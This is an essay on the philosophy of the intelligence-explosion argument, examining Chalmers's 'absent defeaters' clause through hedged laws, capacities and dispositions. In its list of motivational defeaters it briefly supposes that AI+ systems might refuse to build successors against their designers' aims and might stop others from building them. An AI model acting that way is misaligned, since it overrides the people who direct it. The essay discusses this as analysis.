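# Defeaters to the singularity argument and the "absent defeaters" clause

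## The argument for an intelligence explosion and what counts as a defeater

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one. Many writers call this the singularity, a name that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. Some use the name more loosely for any technological change so fast that its consequences become unpredictable.

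The statistician Irving John Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

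The argument moves quickly from what a machine could do to what would happen. A machine that could design a better one might not be inclined to, its owners might forbid it, or a war might destroy the factories first. In the same passage, Good says the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso concerns whether people would benefit from the machine, not whether the explosion would happen.

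The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke about the intelligence explosion at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion.

### The premises and their time frames

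Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him leave aside whether such systems would be conscious, and he assumes to begin with that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system. The argument then runs as follows:

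1. The equivalence premise: AI will exist, before long and absent defeaters.
2. The extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. The amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. The conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means roughly within centuries, with perhaps an extra century allowed. Chalmers chose these figures to be conservative. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. A fifty-year setback on the way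 to AI fits easily within the first window, but the same setback between AI and AI+ would strain the second, and the clause would have to account for it.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI, so absent defeaters, there will be AI. His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He later trusted this second argument less and gave it a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers 2012), which answers 26 commentaries on the original paper. One problem was that intelligence might arise very rarely in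 the universe, and only beings lucky enough to have evolved it could reason from the fact that it evolved.

To support the extension premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction does not qualify, and emulation alone may not either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning probably does, because people who reach AI with a learning algorithm can then improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers thinks a non-extendible method would also be enough, because it would soon help people find an extendible one.

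The amplification premise makes Good's reasoning explicit. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is created by AIₙ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series produces the next, and if enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, there will be AI++. The argument depends mainly on the claim that every system in the series can produce the next. To support this claim, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, according to which increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

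Simple arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on this thesis. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and, for illustration, placing AI++ at a hundred times human intelligence. If each generation gains 10%, a series that starts at the human level passes that mark in its forty-ninth generation. As an example of how the thesis might fail, Chalmers describes gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%. But the thesis only has to hold for one class of systems that people can create, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

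### From capacity to manifestation

Each of these supporting arguments shows, at most, that some system will be able to do something, not that it will do it. The emulation argument is about people's capacity to emulate a brain, and the proportionality thesis is about the capacity to design. Chalmers therefore adds a principle, in a footnote, that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, is sufficiently motivated to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. He calls doing the thing the manifestation of the capacity. For example, a violinist who can play a concerto will not play it if she would rather go home or if the hall is on fire, but she still has the ability.

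A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, whether human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create other intelligent systems. (In epistemology, a defeater is a condition that undermines a belief, for example by cancelling or weakening its justification, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*.) The footnote also limits defeaters to two kinds. If capacity, motivation and favourable circumstances together suffice for the act, then a capacity that goes unused must have lacked the motivation or the circumstances. Chalmers accordingly calls the two kinds motivational and situational defeaters.

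In the amplification argument, Chalmers treats it as true by definition that AIₙ, absent defeaters, manifests its capacity to create intelligent systems. The substantive claim is that AIₙ has this capacity. Without the "absent defeaters" clause, the argument would show only that each system, if created, could create the next. The clause lets Chalmers conclude that these systems will be created, provided there are no defeaters at any step from the first human-level system to the last generation before superintelligence.

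Chalmers warns against reading "defeater" as anything that would prevent a singularity. The argument would then conclude only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it, which he reasonably calls near-trivial, since the same can be said of any event. At least one early critic did read the clause this way, as covering anything that might get in the way of the premises. Chalmers's definition is narrower and excludes some things that would stop an explosion completely. Suppose that no possible system could be much more intelligent than the most intelligent humans. There would be no superintelligence, but this limit would not be a defeater on his definition, because it would not prevent anyone from using a capacity that exists. If the limit is real, the amplification premise is false even with the "absent defeaters" clause.

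The narrow definition of a defeater makes the conclusion substantive, because it commits Chalmers to the claim that only failures of will or circumstance could prevent superintelligence. He allows that the boundary is blurred, since a shortage of resources might count either as a circumstance that blocks a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there, but he thinks this matters little for his purposes.

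### Three kinds of obstacle

Intelligence is a disputed notion, so Chalmers restates the argument without it. He starts with a capacity G that is self-amplifying, meaning that increases in G go along with at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. Programming skill might be such a capacity. He adds a second capacity, H, which people care about for its own sake and which rises with G, such as skill at science or at some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than their own, then absent defeaters both G and H will explode. He summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and each term corresponds to a way the explosion could fail.

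Structural obstacles are reasons why no self-amplifying capacity exists. Human beings might already be close to the upper limit of possible intelligence, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. Higher levels might exist that human beings are not clever enough to start building towards, which he calls a failure of takeoff. Or there might be diminishing returns, as in the series that stalls at 21%, which he regards as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability among people can produce large differences in what they achieve. He suggests that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it covers a single step, and the proportionality thesis has to hold over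 a long series of steps.

Correlation obstacles arise if G explodes but no other capacity of interest does. Systems might keep getting better at programming while barely improving at solving scientific problems, waging war or making peace. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely such abilities are correlated. But he points out that G does not have to correlate with H directly, since a system that is poor at H might still be good at designing systems that excel at it.

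Manifestation obstacles, where the capacities exist but go unused, are the only obstacles that count as defeaters. A structural or correlation obstacle shows that one of the argument's assumptions is false, so anyone who proposes one is rejecting the argument. Someone who predicts a defeater can accept every premise as Chalmers wrote it and still expect no superintelligence.

### The defeaters Chalmers lists

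He counts disasters and resource shortages among the situational defeaters. A global war or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology ("gray goo") might end technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives. Artificial systems might themselves cause such a disaster. He also observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of a resource such as energy. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and he expects AI+ systems to find further sources. He says much the same of money and other social resources.

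The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of Chalmers's commentators, pointed out that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and argued that a catastrophe was predictable. Prinz reasoned that if singularities are likely, one has probably happened already, and humans are probably simulations run by superintelligent creators, who would destroy them before they became a threat. He also mentioned disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Chalmers disputed the simulation argument, saying that most simulations would probably run unobserved and so pose little danger to their creators. He replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not" to the more ordinary catastrophes, and said he was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

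Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. As AI and AI+ come closer, most people may not want to create them. Governments or other bodies may use legal, financial or military means to prevent the work, although Chalmers doubts that they could do so indefinitely. AI+ systems may also decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. They may be able to stop others from creating successors too.

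Chalmers classes prevention as a motivational defeater. This makes sense if one treats humanity, or the whole population of intelligent systems, as a single agent that can build AI+ but on balance chooses not to, though Chalmers does not spell this out. The point affects how one reads his verdict, because a motivational defeater in his sense can stop people who badly want to go on. To researchers whose laboratory the police have shut down, the raid is as much an unfavourable circumstance as a flood would be.

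He finds no knockdown argument against any of the three kinds of obstacle. Manifestation obstacles seem to him the most serious, and he thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind of defeater, though he adds that it is far from obvious that there will be any. He gives only brief reasons for these judgments and attaches no probabilities to them. The argument's conclusion assumes that the obstacles he takes most seriously are absent, so someone who knows only that the argument is sound does not yet know whether to expect superintelligence.

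### Other lists

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) adopts Chalmers's classification and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as the manifestation obstacles, but not resource shortages. He adds that the laws of physics will probably rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but he thinks present computers are so far from the physical limits that an enormous transformation would still be possible. He says engineering difficulties might halt the process well before it reaches those limits. In Chalmers's terms, a physical limit is a structural obstacle. Engineering difficulties are harder to classify, because one that nobody can ever overcome is a missing capacity, while one that people could overcome with more money or effort looks like a defeater.

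Hutter calls disinclination the "most (but not very) likely defeater" and presents this as agreement with Chalmers. They agree only loosely, because Chalmers's motivational defeaters include both disinclination and active prevention, which Hutter lists separately. Hutter's estimate is also not independent, since he says at the outset that he shares Chalmers's opinions on nearly everything. He assumes for the rest of the paper that no defeater occurs.

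In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, list four "speed bumps" on the way to AI, a term that suggests delay more than prevention. The four are an end to Moore's law (the decades-long exponential growth in computing power), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and disinclination, under which they include active prevention. Collapse and disinclination match entries on Chalmers's list of defeaters. The exhaustion of easy discoveries, where each advance takes more effort than the one before, is close to what Chalmers calls diminishing returns, which are not a defeater on his definition. An end to Moore's law may or may not count as a defeater, depending on whether the growth stopped because chips had reached a physical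 limit or because nobody would pay for the next factory.

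## Whether "absent defeaters" empties the argument

In 2009, before he published the argument, Chalmers presented it in a talk at the City University of New York. Someone asked him afterwards what he meant by defeaters, and a philosopher in the audience took his answer to mean anything that people or nature could do to hinder the development of artificial intelligence. The philosopher objected that, on this understanding, Chalmers had claimed only that something is true unless something else proves it false.

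The 2010 paper largely answers this objection. Its definition of defeaters covers only what keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, and Chalmers sorts defeaters into kinds, which the critic had complained he did not do. But the objection has a stronger version. Suppose three centuries pass without superintelligence, and a defender of the argument looks back, finds a war, a funding crisis or a change in the public mood, and calls it the defeater. If such an event can always be found, and it usually can, the narrow definition protects the conclusion from refutation about as well as the broad one would have.

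### Where the content lies

In most of Chalmers's supporting arguments, the words "absent defeaters" appear only in the conclusion. For example, no premise of the emulation argument mentions defeaters. Chalmers adds them when he moves from what people can do to what they will do, a step he treats as true by definition. One premise of the amplification argument does contain the clause, but Chalmers derives that premise from two definitional claims and one substantive claim about what each system can create.

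So the critic is right that one step, "If they can, they will, unless something prevents it", is close to empty, and Chalmers does not claim otherwise. Only the claims about capacity could turn out to be false. They rule out a good deal, such as a world in which the brain cannot be emulated for centuries and no other route to AI works, or one in which cleverer systems are no better at design. Prinz, who thinks a defeater is predictable, still calls the hedged conclusion a substantive claim.

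The philosopher Nancy Cartwright reads scientific laws in a similar way. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) describes her view that a typical law ascribes a capacity to things of some kind. Magnets, for example, have a capacity to attract steel, but this doesn't settle whether a particular paper clip will move, because other influences may be at work. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone could confirm a claim about capacities if it implied no regularities in behaviour. Their doubt is harder to answer for Chalmers than for magnets. People learned about magnets from many nails and clips, most of which moved, but there are no past intelligence explosions to learn from, so the evidence has to come from the separate steps.

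The word "capacity" also causes a complication. People cannot yet emulate a human brain, and the premise that they will be able to before long assumes that neuroscientists keep working for decades. A nuclear war in the meantime would keep people from ever acquiring the capacity, rather than from using it. Yet Chalmers's own example of a defeater is a war that sets back technological capacity. His definition covers this case only if the relevant capacity is the one people have now to learn how to build such systems, in the sense that a child who has never held a violin can learn to play one. The premises remain substantive on this reading, but they become harder to check, because people's inability to build such systems now does not show that they cannot learn to.

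The economist Robin Hanson, another of Chalmers's commentators, also found the conclusion too weak, though not because of the clause. As Chalmers summarizes him, intelligence is already growing through culture and through the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, and this growth will reach AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time frame. Three points per decade would add 90 points in 300 years, AI+ at best, and he saw little reason to expect culture to close the gap within centuries. The time frame therefore gives the conclusion some of its content, because without it no delay in reaching superintelligence could count against the conclusion.

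### Whether the premises chain

Whether Chalmers can infer his hedged conclusion from three hedged premises depends on what the hedge means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), which surveys hedged generalisations in science, discusses accounts on which such a clause excludes disturbing factors and others on which it means "normally".

Suppose the clause excludes defeaters. Let N₁ be the claim that no defeater occurs on the way to AI, N₂ the claim that none occurs between AI and AI+, and N₃ the claim that none occurs between AI+ and AI++. The premises are then:

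- If N₁, there will be AI.
- If there is AI and N₂, there will be AI+.
- If there is AI+ and N₃, there will be AI++.

Together the premises entail that there will be AI++ if N₁, N₂ and N₃ all hold. The reasoning is valid and fits the paper, where Chalmers notes that defeaters could arise at each stage. But the clause in the conclusion is now a stronger assumption than the clause in any single premise. N₃ alone has to cover every generation from AI+ to superintelligence, which could mean dozens if each is 10% more intelligent than the last.

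If the clause means "normally", the reasoning can fail. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, takes "normally" to mean "with high objective probability", and multiplying high probabilities gives a lower one. If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of getting through all three is about 73%. Over forty-nine generations, a 99% chance at each step leaves a 61% chance overall, and a 95% chance at each step leaves about 8%, so the series would normally fail even though each step normally succeeds.

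A chain of claims about what is normal can also fail for a reason other than small risks adding up. University students are normally adults, and adults normally work full time, but students normally do not. Similarly, AI might normally lead to AI+, and AI+, considered by itself, might normally lead to AI++, but the usual route from AI to AI+ might frighten governments into stopping all further work.

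Chalmers avoids both problems by assuming that no defeater occurs at any step, but his argument then implies nothing about how likely that assumption is to be true.

### What would count against the argument

Chalmers's definitions make it hard to describe the obvious refutation of the argument, which would be centuries without a defeater and without AI++. An event is a defeater only if it prevents something, so a war that interrupts AI research for a decade is not a defeater if the work then resumes and succeeds. And whenever people have a capacity and do not use it, something must, by definition, have prevented them. Nobody could therefore observe a period in which the capacity existed, no defeater occurred and AI++ still failed to arrive. People could, however, observe a long period in which many of them wanted to build such systems, had the money, machines and legal freedom to do it,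 and made no progress. The reasonable conclusion would then be that the capacity was missing and that one of the premises was false.

A few centuries free of major wars, shortages, prohibitions and second thoughts might never come. Peter Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal* (1999), points out that many hedged laws appear to have no instances, because other things never are equal. Planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but no actual planet does, partly because the other planets pull on it. Astronomers can still test that law against an actual orbit, because they can calculate how far the other planets will pull a planet off its ellipse. But nobody has a theory for calculating how many years of delay a given war or ban should cause, so it is hard to test Chalmers's prediction against a century that includes such events.

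Evidence against individual premises could come sooner. In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers gives a timetable for brain emulation, which he admits is a seat-of-the-pants estimate. He thinks it more than likely that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (how the connections change) very well. He allows another century for any remaining internal structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its environment. If well-funded laboratories in 2100 could not reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron, this would count against the emulation argument two centuries before his timetable ran out. It would not refute the equivalence premise, because people might reach AI without emulation, for example by machine learning.

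Decades of determined work on systems that matched people but never surpassed them would be telling evidence against the extension premise. A limit far above human ability would not affect the premise. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limits, Chalmers replied that the premise needs only a small, finite extension.

If each gain in intelligence were half the size of the last, three or four generations would be enough to suggest that the proportionality thesis fails. But whether it fails depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. For example, a series that starts at 100 and gains 10% per generation reaches about 10,670 after forty-nine generations, more than a hundred times its starting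 value. If the same systems are scored by the natural logarithm of that number, the series only doubles, from about 4.6 to about 9.3, and the gain per generation falls from about 2% to about 1%.

Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. This restriction is reasonable but loose, so anyone who wants to test the thesis should choose the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, a defender could avoid unfavorable results by changing the measure, with little need to appeal to defeaters.

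### Hedged laws in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science call such clauses ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clauses and have argued about them for decades, mostly with economics, biology and psychology in mind. Earman and Roberts begin with the economic law that if demand for a product increases while supply stays constant, the price will increase. The law is false as stated, since a natural disaster might disrupt the market or the sellers might not know that demand has gone up. One can add exceptions, but the list has no obvious end. Adding "so long as nothing interferes" instead risks reducing the law to the claim that the price will rise unless it doesn't. In 1993 Marc Lange presented this as a dilemma in which many supposed laws are either false or empty. The critic at Chalmers's talk was in effect saying that his argument was empty.

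Lange credited the dilemma to Carl Hempel's 1988 work on provisos, but Earman and Roberts argue that Hempel was addressing a different problem. A proviso in Hempel's sense is the assumption, made when applying a theory to a particular case, that no factors are at work except those taken into account. For example, an astronomer who uses Newton's theory to predict the motion of two bodies might assume that only their mutual gravity acts on them. Hempel saw that she can state this assumption without ruling out magnetism, friction, radiation pressure and even the influence of angels one by one, because Newton's theory has a term for the total force on a body. She can assume that the total force on each body equals the gravitational force from the other, which excludes everything else, including influences that nobody has thought of.

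One can close Chalmers's clause in the same way, by assuming that every system that can create a more intelligent one does so, which excludes all defeaters. But the two cases differ in what people can measure. Physicists can calculate the total force on a body from its mass and acceleration, without knowing where the force comes from. One can't tell whether anyone is leaving a capacity unused without knowing what they could have done, and the best evidence of that is usually what they do.

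Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that the lack of evidence is fatal to hedged laws. They set aside hedges that people use only because they are too lazy to spell out the conditions. For example, the law that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature seems to need endless exceptions, such as when someone is hammering on the end of the bar. A physicist can replace them all with the condition that there are no external stresses on the bar's boundary. Where no such replacement is possible, they argue, the hedged law predicts nothing. If all Fs are Gs, other things being equal, then knowing that something is an F does not tell anyone that it will be a G, or even how probable this is, because other things may not be equal. Assuming that they are equal helps only if someone can check the assumption, and in that case one may as well replace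 the hedge with the checkable condition.

Chalmers could replace "absent defeaters" with conditions that an observer could check, such as no nuclear war, no enforced ban, no collapse in funding, and at least one capable group that wants to continue. The result would be a prediction that could be proved wrong, but it would also be more likely to be false than the original, since something not on the list might intervene.

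Earman and colleagues accept that hedged statements can be useful. They imagine an oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal. Read as a law, they argue, her sentence is untestable, but it can point to testable claims, for example that lung cancer is more probable among smokers than among non-smokers. One can similarly treat Chalmers's conclusion as shorthand for his arguments about emulation, extendible methods and proportionality, and judge it by them. But the oncologist is in a stronger position, because she can compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, which helps her to distinguish a cause that is sometimes blocked from something that is not a cause. Chalmers cannot make such a comparison, because he is predicting a single event in a single history.

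### Independent explanations for exceptions

In 1995 the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a way to save hedged laws from emptiness. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, anyone who asserts such a law makes a kind of promise to cite an interfering factor whenever the law fails. To stop people from inventing factors for the purpose, they require that the factor explain something else as well. In Earman and Roberts's informal statement, the law that every F goes with a G, other things being equal, is true and not vacuous if it meets three conditions:

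1. F and G are properties of a kind that can appear in laws, which perhaps means that they make no essential reference to particular places, times or objects.
2. Whenever there is an F without a G, some other fact explains why, either alone or together with the law. This fact must also explain something that does not follow logically from the absence of G and does not depend on it causally.
3. There is at least one actual F for which either the law explains the presence of a G or an independent fact explains its absence.

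Chalmers's conclusion is a time-bound prediction about one civilisation, so the test applies more naturally to the generalisation behind it. Let F be the capacity to create more intelligent systems, and G the creation of such systems. Suppose there is a nuclear war and AI++ never arrives. The war explains this, because it destroyed the chip factories and killed the engineers. It passes the test easily because it also explains the burnt cities, the collapse of trade and the radioactive fallout, none of which is entailed or caused by the absence of AI++.

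Suppose AI++ fails to arrive and a defender of the argument says that some unknown obstacle must have intervened. The only reason to believe in this obstacle is the failure itself, and the obstacle explains nothing else that anyone can name, so the excuse fails the test. It could pass later if someone identified the obstacle and found its other effects. Until then, the defender should treat the absence of AI++ as evidence against the premises.

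A loss of interest among researchers passes if they have told colleagues they find the work distasteful, or have moved to other fields. If the only sign of their reluctance is that they have not built AI++, this defeater is no better than the unknown obstacle.

The third condition is easy to meet, because one explained failure is enough. A civilisation that could have built more intelligent systems but blew itself up first would meet it. The generalisation could then count as non-vacuously true even if there were no intelligence explosion anywhere in the universe.

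Even a law that passes the whole test may be absurd. Earman and Roberts give the example that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. If a sphere does not conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about the sphere, including some of its thermodynamic properties. The law therefore appears to meet the conditions, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Earman and colleagues make the same point with the claim that white substances are safe for people to consume. Almost any F passes the test as long as the absence of G always has an independent explanation, so hedged laws remain nearly as empty as before. The test also presupposes determinism, so it does not allow for failures that happen by chance.

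So even a real war would not vindicate Chalmers. Suppose an alchemist in 1600 claims that, absent defeaters, he will turn lead into gold in his furnace. His patron dies, then plague closes the town, then a siege cuts off his fuel. These misfortunes are real and explain much besides the lack of gold, but he would have failed without them, because no furnace can turn lead into gold. A war might likewise end a research programme that was never going to produce AI++. Calling the war a defeater assumes that the programme would otherwise have succeeded, and the war is no evidence of that.

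### Strevens's defence of hedges

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, tries to tie the clause to a particular causal mechanism, which may be one that nobody yet understands. On his account, the clause limits a generalisation about the mechanism's effects to cases in which the mechanism has the conditions it needs, nothing interferes with it and nothing undoes its effects. Scientists need not be able to list these conditions. He imagines that they find a population of grey ravens and conclude that not all ravens are naturally black. Decades later, they discover that a pollutant has been blocking the development of fully black plumage. They then decide that the grey birds never counted against the claim that all ravens are naturally black, because that claim was about the ravens' natural colouring mechanism.

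This resembles what the defender does in looking back over three centuries for something to blame. Earman and Roberts worry, in discussing Lange, that a scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference whenever the data went against it. They note that some critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing this. The grey ravens are different because the pollutant also causes other developmental problems, which researchers can look for without assuming anything about what colour ravens should be, so this excuse passes the test that the unknown obstacle failed.

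Strevens also gives an example of a hedged claim that is false. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation brought lower unemployment. Governments tolerated inflation in the late 1960s and early 1970s, perhaps partly for this reason, and both inflation and unemployment rose. A mechanism does produce the expected relationship as long as people's expectations about inflation stay constant. But Strevens argues that the claim can't be saved by treating changing expectations as interference, because the economists meant to describe the mechanisms actually driving Western economies, and those mechanisms easily allowed expectations to change.

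Chalmers's argument relies on a loop in which more intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones. If a war interferes with this loop from outside, the "absent defeaters" clause covers the failure. But if the loop runs freely and its gains still dwindle to nothing, the claim about the loop is false even with the clause.

Chalmers is harder to hold to his claim than the economists were to theirs, because they were describing economies that already existed, whereas nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. He also needs the loop to work for only one class of systems that people can create. If it stalls for one class, a defender can say that people should have tried another, without mentioning a defeater. This seems a larger loophole than the clause itself, and defining "defeater" does not close it.

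### Three questions about any proposed defeater

The clause is least open to abuse when whoever proposes a defeater can answer three questions about it.

1. Is it a defeater or a false premise? If a war stops people who could have built AI++, Chalmers's argument may still be sound. If they could never have built it, one of his premises is false. The two histories might look much the same to the people living through them.

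2. Could someone identify it without first knowing that the explosion had failed? Wars, statutes and budget cuts leave traces of their own. It is better still if people agree beforehand on how severe a war or a budget cut would have to be to count, since every century has some of each.

3. Would it prevent superintelligence or only delay it? Because Chalmers's premises have time frames, the answer depends partly on dates. A war that put AI back by eighty years could still leave it within his window of centuries. A setback of a thousand years would defeat the prediction as he dated it, even if superintelligence came in the end.

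## Telling a defeater from a false premise

Chalmers's principle is that people who can do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. This suggests a way to decide whether an obstacle is a defeater or shows that a premise is false. If an obstacle has kept AI++ from appearing, we can ask whether the same builders would have succeeded with plenty of motivation and in reasonably favourable circumstances. If they would have, the obstacle was a defeater. If not, they lacked the capacity, and one of the premises is false.

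The test works well at the extremes. A war that destroys the builders' factories is a defeater, and a limit on intelligence just above the human level makes a premise false. The test is less reliable for most of the obstacles that critics raise, which lie between these extremes. "Reasonably favourable" has no fixed standard, and philosophers have found counterexamples to the kind of conditional the test relies on.

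### How favourable is "reasonably favourable"?

Suppose each generation of AI systems is 10% more intelligent than the last but takes ten times as much power to design. If the first generation needs a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, the nineteenth needs more power than the Sun emits. The eighteenth would be less than six times as intelligent as a human, far short of the hundred times Chalmers uses to illustrate AI++.

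Suppose each unit of energy yields less intelligence than the one before, until a generation knows how to design the next and would do so if it had the power. We could call this a shortage of energy, which is a situational defeater and doesn't refute the argument. We could also call it diminishing returns, in which case the proportionality thesis fails and the argument is unsound. Chalmers puts resource limits among the situational defeaters and diminishing returns among the structural obstacles, but here both terms describe the same fact.

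Chalmers grants that resource limits make the distinction between a defeater and a false premise less clear, but says that this "will not matter much for our purposes". The distinction doesn't matter for listing what might prevent a singularity or estimating how likely one is, because an obstacle has the same effect whatever we call it. But it does matter for deciding whether the argument is sound. Suppose an economist proved that energy would run out at the eighteenth generation of AI. She would have refuted Chalmers's argument if the shortage counts as making a premise false, but if it counts as a defeater, she would only have described a case that the "absent defeaters" clause excludes.

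People who use the test therefore have to decide what counts as favourable circumstances. If these include whatever the builders need, every shortage is a defeater, and only a limit that no resources could overcome would make a premise false. If they include only what the builders will actually have, no shortage is a defeater, which contradicts Chalmers's own list. A sensible middle course is to include the most resources that people could provide within his time frame if they were willing. The nineteenth generation then counts against the premise, because nobody could obtain a second Sun within a few centuries, while a funding crisis that halves a laboratory's budget counts as a defeater. This standard is vague too, but people can at least estimate the amount before they know the outcome.

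Philosophers often distinguish a general ability from the ability to do something here and now. A violinist without a violin, for example, still has the general ability to play. Chalmers's premises must be about general abilities, since otherwise any shortage would make them false. But a general ability to build AI++, given enough power, is a poor reason to expect AI++ if nobody will ever have that much power.

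### Masks and finks

The test depends on what the builders would do under certain conditions, and many philosophers once analysed dispositions in the same way. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* sets out the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is fragile at a given time if and only if it would break if struck then. Rudolf Carnap, Gilbert Ryle and W. V. Quine all accepted something close to one half of this, that a fragile thing would break if struck, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most philosophers now think the analysis is false.

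One kind of counterexample is a mask, or antidote. A poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it, but as *Unfinkable dispositions* points out, it may be false that a particular person would die if she swallowed it. She may have taken an antidote, which blocks the effect without making the substance any less poisonous.

Similarly, a laboratory's researchers might be eager and well funded, yet fail at every attempt because a rival is secretly corrupting their training runs. If the circumstances count as favourable, the test wrongly implies that the researchers lack the capacity. The sabotage should count as unfavourable. But if the only reason for saying so is that it prevented success, "favourable" just means that nothing prevented success, and the test is empty. Someone has to find evidence of the sabotage other than the failure itself, for example by examining the machines.

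The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a second kind of counterexample in 1994, when he described a machine he called an electro-fink. It detects when a conductor touches a wire and can cut the current at that moment. The wire is live until someone touches it, yet nobody who touched it would get a shock. In general, a fink removes a disposition just when the disposition would otherwise show itself.

An efficient inspectorate could act as a fink by leaving laboratories alone until one starts the run that would produce AI++, and then seizing its chips. Until then the laboratory has the capacity and nobody has interfered with it, but it would fail if it tried. Chalmers would classify the inspectorate as active prevention and so as a defeater. The test gives this result only if the circumstances count as unfavourable all along, even while the inspectors are doing nothing.

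Martin's machine can also work in reverse, by making a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) describes the general case, in which a thing lacks a disposition but would gain it, and show it at once, if the relevant stimulus occurred. Ambitious research is often like this. In 1961 nobody was able to land a person on the Moon, but the American attempt produced the ability within eight years. So people who would succeed if they tried may not have the capacity yet.

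This affects only one half of the test. Chalmers's principle implies that motivated builders who fail in favourable circumstances lacked the capacity. To show that an obstacle was merely a defeater, the test must also assume that builders who would succeed in those circumstances have the capacity now, and this does not follow from the principle.

*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* recounts the reformed analysis that Lewis proposed to deal with finks. Roughly, one asks what would happen if the thing kept the property that underlies its disposition for long enough. If we imagine that the laboratory keeps its chips, the inspectorate no longer makes the researchers look incapable. The analysis does not help with the sabotage, because the researchers keep everything they had and still fail. It also makes the Moon case harder, because the engineers of 1961 succeeded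 by changing what they knew and had. They had at most the capacity to learn, and Chalmers's premises about the future have to rely on a capacity of that sort.

Failures are also hard to interpret because people sometimes fail, for no interesting reason, at things they are able to do. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the conditional analysis of "could have done otherwise" from David Hume through G. E. Moore to the later criticisms by J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer. Austin's best-known example is a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He wanted to, he tried, and nothing was wrong with the green. A civilisation with the capacity to build AI++ might fail in the same way, so one failure in good conditions is some evidence against a premise. Many failures by independent groups are much stronger evidence.

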